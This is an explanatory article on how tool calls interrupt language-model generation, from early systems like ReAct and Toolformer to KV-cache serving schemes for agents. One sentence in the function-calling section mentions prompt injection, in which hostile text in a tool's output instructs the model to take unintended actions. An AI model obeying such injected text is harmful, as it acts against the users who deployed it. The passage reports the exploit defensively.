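# Tool use in large language models: how external calls interrupt generation

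## How a language model generates text, and where a tool call breaks in

A large language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to follow the text it is given. Software repeats this computation to produce an essay, a program or one side of a conversation. On its own, the network has no access to today's weather, a company's database or a working calculator. With tool use, or function calling, the model writes a request for an outside function, other software runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Chat assistants search the web this way, and coding agents open files and run tests.

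Normally the model generates nothing while the function runs. This pause and its drawbacks follow from how a model generates text.

### Tokens and sampling

Language models work on tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. *Key Concepts*, a guide to the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the example of "tokenization", which Qwen's software splits into "token" and "ization". Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens, and in English a token covers roughly three to four characters. A few tokens, called control tokens, mark structure, such as the end of a document or the beginning and end of a speaker's turn, and represent no text. Tool calls depend on these control tokens.

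At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This is autoregressive generation. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

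p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A user's request supplies the first tokens, called the prompt, and the model generates the rest one at a time until it produces an end token or reaches a length limit. The tokens to the right of the bar are the model's context. At each step, the model can use only this context and the parameters fixed by training.

Tool use depends on the fact that the formula does not include a token's source. A token supplied by a weather service enters the condition in the same way as one the model sampled, and only their content, their position and the markers around them distinguish the two.

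### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from layers in which tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. For each token i an attention layer computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and of every token before it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. With d for the length of the vectors and both sums running from the first token to token i:

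aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ·kₜ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Because the sums stop at i, no later token can alter a key or value that the model has already computed. Serving software therefore stores the keys and values in a KV cache, so the model does not have to process the whole text again for every new token. For the 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, an older open model, Kwon and colleagues put the cache's size at 800 kilobytes per token, which covers two vectors of 5,120 numbers in each of 40 layers, at two bytes per number. Each entry depends on every token before it, so the same word has a different entry in another place, and changing an early token invalidates the entries for everything after it.

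A compact notation from *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on sharing such caches between models, covers every case that matters here:

(y, ΔC) = F(x, C)

The model F takes new input x and an existing cache C, and returns the next token y along with the cache entries ΔC for x. In the first phase, prefill, x is the entire prompt and C is empty. All the tokens are known, so the hardware processes them in parallel, and its arithmetic speed usually determines how long this takes. In the second phase, decode, x is the single token the model just sampled. Each step has to wait for the one before it, and the hardware spends most of the time moving parameters and cache entries through memory.

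*Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate case called append prefill, in which x is a batch of new tokens and C is a long stored history. A tool result enters the model this way. Across the paper's three records of agent sessions, the median history was 70,000 to 131,000 tokens. The median addition per round was about 900 to 2,200 tokens, and the model's median output per round was 216 to 404 tokens.

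### One weather question, token by token

In a worked example on Hugging Face's page *Tool use*, a user asks Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B for the current temperature in Paris. This is a small open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it.

The developer first describes the available function, giving its name (get_current_temperature), a sentence on what it does, and its two arguments (a location and a unit), but not its code. A chat template then combines this description, the developer's instructions and the user's question into one token sequence, in the layout the model learned in training. Qwen3's template, which resembles the Hermes one, puts tool definitions between tags in the system message, the block of instructions at the top, and adds a note on how to write a call. OpenAI does much the same for the models behind its paid service and bills developers for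 the definitions as input tokens. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, as does the sample weather prompt in the library OpenAI publishes for its open-weight models' prompt format.

Prefill processes all of that, and then sampling begins. Given a tool definition and a question that matches it, the likely continuation is a call rather than a sentence about the weather. The model generates an opening tag, a short record in JSON (a plain-text notation for structured data), and a closing tag. The record names the function and gives "Paris, France" and "celsius" as its arguments; the model filled in France and Celsius, which the user had not mentioned. After the closing tag, the model samples one more token, the control token that ends its turn.

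Generation stops here because the serving software compares each sampled token with a list of stop tokens and leaves the decode loop when it finds a match. According to Qwen, most serving frameworks look for an end-of-sequence token but don't recognize an end-of-turn token, so the Qwen team registers the end-of-turn token as the end-of-sequence token. In a Hugging Face thread, users of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b traced a failure to make several calls at once to an edit in the model's files that had removed the end-of-call token from the stop list.

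Next, a tool-call parser searches the raw output for the tags and converts the text between them into a structured request. This step can fail. *Tool Calling*, a page in the documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, warns that when the model generates without constraints, the arguments may be malformed or may not match the tool's definition.

If the parser succeeds, the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, looks up the function and runs it with the arguments from the call. Hugging Face writes that "a model cannot actually call the tool itself," and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Claude's context contains the tool's definition and later its result, but never the program that produced the result.

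In the Paris example, that program is a stub that returns 22 for any city. The harness appends "22" to the conversation as a tool result and applies the chat template again. Qwen3's template wraps the result in its own tags and formats it as a special kind of user message, putting the program's output where a person's words would normally go. Another marker opens a new assistant turn. The model processes the added tokens, and sampling resumes, producing the sentence "The temperature in Paris, France right now is 22°C" followed by the end-of-turn token. This time the parser finds no call, so the harness shows the sentence to the user.

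| Stretch of the token sequence | Where the tokens come from | How the model processes them |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool definition | Developer, through the chat template | Prefill |
| Question about Paris | User, through the chat template | Prefill |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | Chat template | Prefill |
| Call with "Paris, France" and "celsius" | Sampled by the model | Decode |
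| End-of-turn token | Sampled by the model | Decode, then the software stops |
| "22" and the tags around it | Tool, inserted by the harness | Append prefill |
| Marker that opens a new assistant turn | Chat template | Append prefill |
| Sentence giving the temperature, and end-of-turn token | Sampled by the model | Decode |

The number 22 occurs twice in this sequence. The first occurrence comes from outside the model and makes 22 by far the most likely number to follow, so the model samples it the second time. The sentence to the user is fluent and confident, but it is only as reliable as the stub.

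OpenAI counts five steps in the cycle as a developer meets it:

1. The application sends a request with the tool definitions.
2. It receives a tool call.
3. It runs the code.
4. It sends a second request that includes the output.
5. It receives either a final answer or more calls.

In the latter case, the application goes back to the third step. One pass through model output, execution and return of the result is a round trip, and a long task may need hundreds. Anthropic recommends writing the harness as a loop that checks the stop_reason field in each response and continues while the field indicates a tool call. Any other value ends the loop, whether the model has finished, refused or reached its token limit.

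A model can generate several calls before it stops. In an example from Qwen's *Function Calling*, the user asks for the temperature in San Francisco today and tomorrow, and the model generates calls to two different functions in one turn. The harness runs both and appends their results before it runs the model again. In OpenAI's request format, each call has an identifier that links it to its result.

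### Developer-run and hosted tools

In the Paris example, the developer's harness ran the function. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool traffic on its service works this way, with the developer writing the definition, executing the call and sending back the result. For a few common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic writes the definition and trains Claude on it. The developer still executes the call on their own machine, so these also count as developer-run tools.

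Hosted tools run on the provider's servers. Anthropic's include web search, web page retrieval and a sandbox for executing code. The developer enables a tool and sends one request. Anthropic's servers then run the tool in a loop, feeding each result back to the model, and usually return a finished response. If the loop reaches its iteration limit, the service returns a response marked as paused, and the developer has to send the conversation back for the work to continue. If the model calls a hosted tool and a developer-run tool together, the service waits for the developer's result before running its own tool.

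A hosted tool saves the developer some network round trips, but it still interrupts generation. The tool's output has to enter the context before the model can use it, and the provider's loop handles the interruption instead of the developer's.

### Why generation stops at all

Pausing generation for a tool call creates three difficulties. While the function runs, the server must either keep the conversation's KV cache or discard it and recompute it afterwards. Reasoning text, which many models write before an answer or a call, can drop out of the context between requests if the harness or the template fails to carry it over. The model also generates nothing for this conversation until the function finishes.

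The transformer does not require generation to stop for a tool call, because F accepts any new input x with any cache C. During decode, x is the token just sampled, but a server could instead feed in forty tokens from a search engine between two words of a sentence, using the same append prefill that now handles tool results, and then resume sampling. It could also let the model continue past a call and add the result whenever it arrived, which is the idea behind the asynchronous tool calls of 2026. The architecture still requires new tokens to go at the end of the sequence unless the server recomputes everything after the insertion, and words sampled before a result arrives cannot reflect it.

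Beyond those limits, the stop is a convention set by training formats, which put a call at the end of a turn and its result in the next message, and by serving software, which leaves the decode loop when the turn ends. Any developer who runs an open-weight model can change the serving setting in a minute. The effect of the training format is harder to undo, because a model trained on tool results only between turns may well handle one badly in the middle of a sentence. Whether the stop should remain the convention depends on how much of a drawback it is in practice, and on whether models can learn to do without it and still do their tasks as well.

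## 2021 to 2023: stopping the model to run a tool becomes the standard method

Stopping the model to run a tool became standard practice between December 2021 and June 2023. The research groups that built the early systems at first disagreed about what should happen to the model's text while a tool ran, and whether the model should continue writing afterwards.

### WebGPT, TALM and MRKL

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, a text-based web browser. At each step, their software wrote a summary of the browser's state, which included the question and the visible part of the page. The model then generated one command from a short list, such as searching Bing, clicking a numbered link, scrolling or saving a quotation. The software carried out the command, wrote a new summary and ran the model again with only that summary in its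 context. Text that matched no command counted as an action but had no other effect. In tests, the model could take up to 100 actions before it received the question again, along with the passages it had quoted, and generated an answer.

GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so the team fine-tuned it (trained it further) on about 6,000 recordings of people using the same browser. A second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, picked the best of 64 attempts at each question. Human judges preferred the selected answers to those of the people in the recordings 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69%. A language model could thus already work through a long series of tool calls in 2021. But each command ended WebGPT's current generation and only the summary carried over to the next, so the model never resumed an interrupted text.

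*TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022) keeps the text generated so far and appends the tool's result to it. In the paper's weather example, a user asks how hot it will get in New York. The model generates the name of a weather tool and the region, followed by the delimiter "|result". When the delimiter appears, software stops generation, calls the tool and appends the forecast to the same sequence. The model then continues from there and gives the day's high of 20°C.

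Parisi and colleagues trained TALM with few examples by having it sample tool calls for questions with known answers, then adding the sequences that ended in a right answer to the training data. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a 220-million-parameter TALM model beat a 3-billion-parameter model without tools. The search was easy because the index held only passages that answer the dataset's questions. Every task needed only one tool call.

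*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), from AI21 Labs, describes a system in which a router, rather than the main language model, chooses the tool. The router is a smaller specialized network that passes each input to a module such as a calculator, a database or the general model. The module's output can serve as the final answer, in which case no model has to resume generating. The difficulty lies in turning loose wording into exact arguments. After training on one-digit problems only, the system added numbers of up to nine digits without error, while GPT-3 alone fell from 80% on three-digit sums to 9% on five-digit ones. But when the team trained the system on numerals and tested it on numbers written as words, accuracy dropped to 16%, with all the errors coming from the arguments passed to the calculator.

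### ReAct: thought, action, observation

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) combined a loop of many steps with a text that kept growing. They mostly used handwritten examples instead of training, putting a few in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Each step in an example has a thought (a sentence or two of reasoning), then an action (a tool call), then an observation (the tool's result).

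For factual questions, the model had three actions. *Search* returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page does not exist. *Lookup* returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, and *finish* submits an answer. One handwritten example concerns the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The question is the elevation range of the area that its eastern sector extends into. The example starts with a thought that sets out a plan, followed by a search that finds the orogeny. A lookup of "eastern sector" then returns a sentence that mentions the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns only a note that the name has two meanings, so the next search adds "United States" and returns the figure, 1,800 to 7,000 feet. A system limited to one call could not have recovered from the ambiguous page.

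Yao and colleagues describe this as an enlarged set of actions. If A is the set of tool actions and L the set of all possible texts, the model chooses at each step from

Â = A ∪ L

An action from A changes something outside the model, or at least returns an observation. A thought is an action from L. It returns nothing and only lengthens the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought)

PaLM had no trained token for the end of a call. The examples in its prompt contained observations as well as actions, so if it kept generating after an action, it would make up the observation. The harness had to stop generation after the action and insert the real observation.

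The ReAct paper compared its method with several conditions built from the same examples. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER claims must be labeled as supported, refuted or undecidable. ReAct could take up to seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER.

| Condition | What the model generates | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
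| Standard | Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | Reasoning, then an answer | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency | 21 chains of thought, majority answer | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act | Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | Thoughts and actions | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency if no answer | Both | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct if no clear majority | Both | 34.2 | 64.6 |

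On HotpotQA, PaLM with access to Wikipedia did slightly worse than PaLM answering from memory. Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by only about two points on each test. The best scores came from combining the tool with the model's own knowledge, but systems trained specifically for the two tests scored much higher, at 67.5% and 89.5%.

The tool did change the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA attempts, half by ReAct and half by chain of thought. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning, often a loop in which the model repeated the same thought and action, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, and useless search results caused another 23%.

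The effect was much larger on ALFWorld, a text game in which a player does household tasks, such as examining a paper under a desk lamp, by typing commands. Here the model generated thoughts only occasionally, at points it selected. Over six versions of the prompt, ReAct completed 57% of 134 unseen games on average and 71% at best. Act completed 45% at best. BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert games for each type of task, completed 37%. When the team limited ReAct's thoughts to restating the goal and the current subgoal, its best score fell to 53%.

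*ReAct* attributes the gain to interleaving reasoning with action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this. In its experiments, performance on tasks like ALFWorld depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, disrupted it. The criticism doesn't apply to the loop itself, which Act also used, but it weakens the case that short thoughts between calls produced the gain in 2022. The two-point margins in the table were never strong evidence for that claim.

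With smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct gave the worst HotpotQA results of four methods when the models were only prompted, but the best after they were fine-tuned on 3,000 successful attempts. A fine-tuned ReAct model with 8 billion parameters beat every prompted model with 62 billion.

### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help prediction

Examples of good tool use were scarce, and people had to write most of them. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) generated them automatically from ordinary web text. Their model was GPT-J, with 6.7 billion parameters, and its tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system.

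The procedure first prompts GPT-J to copy a passage and add tool calls to it. At each position in the passage, the software computes the probability that the model would start a call there. It keeps the most likely positions, samples several calls at each one, and runs them all.

Most of these calls are useless, so the next step filters them. It measures how well the model predicts the rest of the passage, xᵢ to xₙ, when some extra text z stands in front of it:

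Lᵢ(z) = − Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

The sum runs from j = i to n, and a lower loss L means better prediction. The weights w are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15 for the next five tokens and zero after that, so a call has to help right where it stands. The filter then compares two quantities:

L⁺ = Lᵢ(call with result)

L⁻ = min( Lᵢ(no call), Lᵢ(call without result) )

It keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold chosen for each tool. The comparison includes the call without its result because the wording of a question can itself be a hint. For example, a question about a river's length makes a number more likely to come next, even without an answer.

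One passage in the training data gives the Nile's length as approximately 6,853 kilometers. A candidate call just before the number queries the question-answering system for the length and gets back "6,853 km". The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic, which uses natural logarithms.

| Next token | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
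| 6 | 5/15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| , | 4/15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 853 | 3/15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| kilometers | 2/15 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| , | 1/15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Weighted loss** | | 1.78 | 1.68 | 0.18 |

L⁻ is the smaller of 1.78 and 1.68, so the difference is 1.68 − 0.18 = 1.50. This call would pass a threshold of 1.0 but not 2.0. With GPT-J's real probabilities, it scored 2.08. A call that divided 85 by 23 in a sentence about "85 patients (23%)" scored −0.02. The filter also makes mistakes. In an advertisement about a fast train to success, a search that returned a pop single called "Fast Train" scored 0.92.

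Finally, the software inserts the surviving calls and their results into the original passages, and the team fine-tunes GPT-J on them. At a threshold of 1.0, the filter left 60,974 examples for Wikipedia search but only 994 for the calculator.

The finished Toolformer model decodes normally until it produces an arrow, the token that separates a call from its result in the training data. The software then interrupts decoding, runs the tool, inserts the result and a closing token, and lets decoding continue. This happens mid-sentence. In one sample, the model writes that 400 out of 1,400 participants passed a test, calls the calculator, receives 0.29, and continues with "29%". The transformer permits this kind of insertion, but it was lost in later chat formats, which put results in a separate message.

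| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (missing facts) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic in words) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Dateset (questions about dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| WebQuestions (open questions) | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

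On facts, arithmetic and dates, a small model with tools beat one about 25 times its size. With calls disabled, it also predicted ordinary text as well as a GPT-J fine-tuned on the same passages without calls. Under normal decoding, which opened a call only when the opening token was the most likely next token, the model called a tool on only 8.5% of the questions in WebQuestions. The researchers therefore let it open a call whenever that token was among the ten most likely.

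GPT-3 still outperformed Toolformer on open-domain questions, for which Toolformer relied on Wikipedia search. Schick and colleagues blame a weak search engine and the model's inability to try another query when the results were poor. Toolformer also could not use the output of one call in another. A question about a footballer's current club, for example, would ideally need the calendar first and then the question-answering system. The training data contained no such chains because the procedure sampled the calls for each tool independently. At inference, the software also allowed only one call per input, to keep the model from calling tools forever.

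Neither method required a new kind of network. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), a survey from the same month, stresses that such models keep the standard objective of predicting missing tokens. That made the approach easy for companies to adopt.

### From plugins to declared functions

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, announced on March 23, 2023, brought tools to a mass-market product. An outside company described its service in a short manifest and a specification written in OpenAPI, a standard format for documenting web services. When a user switched a plugin on, ChatGPT's software put this documentation into the model's context, and the model could then generate requests to the service. The first plugins came from Expedia, Wolfram, Slack and nine other companies. OpenAI also ran two tools of its own, a web browser, which it traced back to WebGPT, and a Python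 interpreter whose session lasted for the whole conversation.

Plugins worked only inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), published on June 13, announced the same ability for developers' own programs. Developers declared each function in JSON Schema, a notation that lists a record's fields and their types. OpenAI had fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to detect when a question needed a function and generate the arguments as JSON. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) called it "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern" with models trained to carry it out.

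*How to call functions with chat models* (2023), an OpenAI notebook of the same date, shows the exchange. A user asks about today's weather, the model asks where they are, and the user names Glasgow. The next response contains a function_call object instead of text, with the name get_current_weather and the arguments "Glasgow, Scotland" and "celsius". The response's finish_reason field reads "function_call". In the notebook's next example, a second request returns rows from a database to the model in a message with the role "function". According to the notebook, a model can go on calling functions indefinitely unless the developer sets a limit.

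This removed much of the guesswork. Developers using ReAct had to write example dialogues and search free text for something that looked like an action. Now a field in the response marked the call, and the arguments had names. The arguments were still sampled text and could be malformed. *OpenAI Functions*, a guide from the web-hosting company Vercel, also warns of invented parameters. Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, later addressed malformed JSON. The new interface did not protect against hostile text in a tool's output. OpenAI acknowledged an exploit in which such text instructed the model to take unintended actions, and advised developers to trust few tools and to ask users for confirmation before any consequential action.

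In this interface, each response could hold one function call, which ended the response. The model generated nothing more until the developer sent a new request with the result. In November 2023 OpenAI allowed several calls in one message, so a request such as "open the car window and turn off the A/C" no longer took multiple round trips. This helps only when no call depends on another's result. According to OpenAI's current guide, developers still define functions with a JSON schema and can also use custom tools for free-form text.

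### Short waits, few calls, little reasoning

Making one blocking request per step was a reasonable design in 2023, given how models used tools then. A calculator or a small Wikipedia index answers quickly, and Schick and colleagues list as a limitation that their model does not account for how much computation a call takes. On HotpotQA, fewer than 1% of ReAct's correct answers took all seven allowed steps. The standard GPT-3.5 had a context of about 4,000 tokens, which two to four rounds of the size that He and colleagues recorded in 2026 would have filled. WebGPT could run to 100 actions because it discarded its context after each one.

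There was also hardly any reasoning to lose. ReAct's thoughts were a sentence or two long and stayed in the prompt as plain text, and the Glasgow response contained only the call. A developer who sent back that response with the tool's result was returning everything the model had written.

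## From 2024: what happens to stored computation while a tool runs

By 2024, many agents needed dozens of tool calls per task, and the growing history sat idle in memory during each call. The GPU that runs the model has limited memory left for KV caches after storing the model's parameters, so a paused conversation's cache takes space from other conversations unless the server discards it.

Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, illustrates the cost of keeping a cache. In each of its 80 layers, it stores a key and a value for 8 heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism with vectors of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes

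2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about 328 kilobytes. A context of 50,000 tokens therefore occupies 16.4 GB for as long as the tool runs. A GPU with 80 GB of memory could hold only four such contexts, even with nothing else on it.

For the cost of discarding, take a task that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step. If the server drops the cache at every tool call, it has to process the whole history each time. Over 50 steps that comes to

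50 × 10,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 1,725,000 input tokens

Over 50 steps, a system that keeps the cache processes the first 10,000 tokens once and 1,000 new tokens at each of the other 49 steps, for a total of 59,000. The gap widens as the task gets longer. At 100 steps, the system processes 109,000 tokens if it keeps the cache and 5,950,000 if it doesn't.

### InferCept: discard, preserve or swap

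*INFERCEPT* (Abhyankar, He and colleagues, 2024) presented the first serving system designed for these pauses. Serving software at the time, including vLLM, treated a tool call as the end of a request. It dropped the cache, and when the result arrived, it put the whole conversation at the back of the queue as a new request.

The team first examined six reasons for a pause. They included a chatbot waiting for its user to reply, since this raises the same choice about what to do with the stored computation.

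| Reason for the pause | Mean duration (seconds) | Basis | Pauses per request | Context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 0.00009 | Measured | 3.75 | 1,422 |
| Wikipedia lookup | 0.69 | Measured | 2.52 | 1,846 |
| ALFWorld text game | 0.09 | Measured | 28.18 | 2,185 |
| Person answering a chatbot | 28.6 | Estimated from reading and typing speeds | 4.45 | 753 |
| Image generation | 20.03 | Partly estimated, includes a person's reply | 6.91 (estimated) | 1,247 |
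| Speech synthesis | 17.24 | Partly estimated, includes a person's reply | 6.91 (estimated) | 1,251 |

No single policy for handling stored computation suits both a call to a calculator and a wait for a person's reply. Abhyankar and colleagues compare three policies by multiplying the GPU memory each one wastes by how long it wastes it. In their equations, C is the number of tokens in the paused context, M is the memory per token, and C_other is the number of tokens in the other requests on the GPU.

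To discard the cache costs nothing during the pause. Afterwards the server needs a time T_fwd(C) to recompute it. Over that time the memory being refilled produces no new tokens, and the other requests have to wait:

Discard = T_fwd(C) · C · M + T_fwd(C) · C_other · M

To preserve the cache wastes its memory for the length of the pause, T_int:

Preserve = T_int · C · M

To swap means copying the cache to the computer's ordinary memory and back. Each transfer takes T_swap(C) and holds up the whole batch of requests, with C_batch tokens:

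Swap = 2 · T_swap(C) · C_batch · M

On a mix of all six workloads, discarding the stored computation wasted 27% of GPU memory-time, and recomputing it took up 37 to 40% of the time the model spent processing tokens. Swapping it out wasted 26% of GPU memory-time. When it was kept in GPU memory, paused requests held nearly half of that memory more than 60% of the time.

InferCept reduces two of these costs before it chooses. It swaps in pieces small enough to transfer while the GPU computes other requests, so that the transfer delays nobody. It also splits recomputation into n chunks and runs them alongside decoding, which leaves some of the GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. Since the memory now fills gradually, the first term of the discard equation halves:

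Chunked discard = T_fwd(C) · C · M / 2 + n · T_fwd(C/n) · C_other · M

For each paused request, the scheduler then takes the smaller of the preserve and chunked-discard figures as the request's potential waste. It sorts the requests by this number and swaps out the most wasteful ones until it has used up the transfer capacity. It preserves or discards each of the rest, whichever wastes less. A returning request keeps its original arrival time instead of going to the back of the queue.

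If chunking leaves the total recomputation time unchanged, the preserve and chunked-discard figures are equal at

T_int = T_fwd(C) · (1/2 + C_other / C)

If recomputation takes two seconds and the other requests hold four times as many tokens as the paused one, keeping the cache wastes less than recomputing it for any pause under nine seconds. A calculator responds much faster than that, while a person typing a reply takes much longer.

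The rule depends on T_int, the length of the pause, which is unknown until the tool returns. If the tool has no profile, InferCept uses the time elapsed so far as its estimate. The estimate starts small, so the system keeps the cache at first and becomes more likely to drop it as the wait continues. With this estimate, InferCept achieved 93% of the performance it reached with exact durations.

At similar latency, InferCept handled 1.6 times vLLM's load with GPT-J-6B on one Nvidia A100, and twice vLLM's load with Llama3-70B on four. With Vicuna-13B, it handled 1.25 times the load on one GPU and 1.8 times on two. These models and GPUs are old now, and the test's contexts of one or two thousand tokens are tiny compared with those of current agents. The tested version of vLLM also discarded every paused cache, but later versions do not discard them all.

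*AugServe* (2025) builds on InferCept but changes the order in which requests run. When requests run in arrival order, those waiting for tools can delay others that are ready for the GPU. *AugServe* selects requests by their current state and adjusts how many tokens the GPU processes in each step. It substantially reduced queueing on InferCept's workload, with OPT-13B on a newer H800 GPU, but required slightly more scheduling work.

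### What prefix caching solves

With prefix caching, serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang now keep a cache's blocks in memory after a response ends, until they need the space for something else. vLLM computes an identifier for each block from its tokens and all the tokens before them. When the next request arrives, the software matches its blocks from the beginning and computes only what comes after the last match. An agent's request repeats its entire history and adds a little at the end, so almost all of it matches.

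If the blocks are still in the cache, the server processes 59,000 input tokens for the 50-step task and needs no information about tools. Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026) report in *TripleKV* that agents find 84.6 to 99.5% of their input tokens in the cache when capacity is sufficient. More sophisticated policies gain little in that situation. In *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran two coding sessions in a cache large enough for both. Standard SGLang and their own system each reused 99.5% of tokens, and their speeds differed by less than 3%.

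The server must still choose what to remove when the histories don't all fit. The usual policy is to evict the least recently used (LRU) blocks. LRU fails for agents because how recently a cache was used doesn't reliably predict when it will be needed next. If one agent started a one-second file read a moment ago and another has just started a ten-minute test suite, LRU evicts the first agent's cache, even though the server will need it sooner.

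Jaiswal and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen3-30B-A3B on an H100 GPU that had 32 GiB left for caches. Twenty concurrent agents accumulated up to 127 GiB of caches. The server had copies on a solid-state drive, but up to 76% of requests had to wait for that drive before producing a token.

*Learning Agent Execution for KV-Cache Management in Agentic Serving* (2026) shows that the advantage of knowing in advance when each agent will run next can disappear with more memory. In a small cache, an idealized policy given this information found 52.3% of prompt tokens already stored, against 39.4% for one given only the time each task would continue. When the cache was twice as large, plain LRU found 74.9%, slightly more than the idealized policy did at that size.

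### Retention times for each tool

*Continuum* (Li, Mang and colleagues, 2025) keeps an agent's cache on the GPU for a limited time, called the time-to-live, after each tool call. Li, Mang and colleagues criticize InferCept for ignoring queueing delays. An agent whose cache has left the GPU must wait for others to free GPU memory, even if the cache was saved in ordinary memory, and it may wait again at every step. InferCept's preserve option also has no time limit, so one unexpectedly long call can occupy GPU memory for minutes.

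Continuum chooses the time-to-live τ for a tool f that maximizes

P(τ, f) · (T · η + R) − τ

P(τ, f) is the share of the tool's past calls that finished within τ seconds, R is the time to rebuild or reload the cache, and T is the average queueing delay after an eviction. The factor η measures how well the number of steps a task has finished predicts the number left. It equals one if every task has the same number of steps and zero if the finished steps give no information about the rest. The final τ is a penalty for holding memory that others could use.

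Suppose a tool's last calls took 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 30 seconds, and a successful wait saves 4 seconds. A limit of 0.5 seconds covers three of the five calls and scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.9. A limit of 1 second scores 2.2, and a limit of 30 seconds scores −26. Continuum would therefore keep the cache for one second and lose it on the 30-second call. In practice, it needs over 100 records for a tool to set the limit this way, and until then it uses the combined records of all tools or a fixed default.

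In tests with Llama-3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, Continuum reduced delay by a factor of 1.12 to 3.66 compared with vLLM, InferCept and other schedulers. Li and colleagues report the largest reduction, a factor of 8.18, for live coding agents on a company's test cluster.

*SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a simpler rule for how long to keep the cache. It starts with the time within which 95% of a tool's past calls finished, and shortens it by up to half as memory fills from 70% to 90%. For code execution, the unshortened time was 2.4 seconds in the paper's data, so when memory is 80% full, the system keeps the cache for 1.8 seconds. The slowest 1% of those calls took at least 28 seconds, so the system stops keeping their caches before they finish. SAGA also sends each session back to the machine that holds its cache.

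On 64 A100s running Llama-3-70B, SAGA finished tasks 1.64 times as fast as a recent version of vLLM with prefix caching and cache-aware routing, a fairer baseline than InferCept's. However, its peak throughput was about 30% lower than that of batch scheduling, which makes it a poor choice for an operator who cares more about total work than about individual waits.

### Order of return and recent behavior

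A server that has to evict an agent's stored computation doesn't need to know exactly how long each tool will run if it knows which agent will return last. In *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) try to predict only this order. They recorded people in their lab using the coding assistant Claude Code. The median session lasted 36 minutes, and at the median, returning tools triggered 20 times as many model requests as users did.

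Tool names alone were too coarse to predict how long a call would run, because the same shell tool can list a directory in 49 milliseconds or run tests for 40 seconds. CacheWise therefore groups past calls by their arguments as well. It uses the matching group to estimate how much longer a call will run, given how long it has already run, and evicts the cache with the longest expected wait. It also prioritizes the requests that need the least additional memory.

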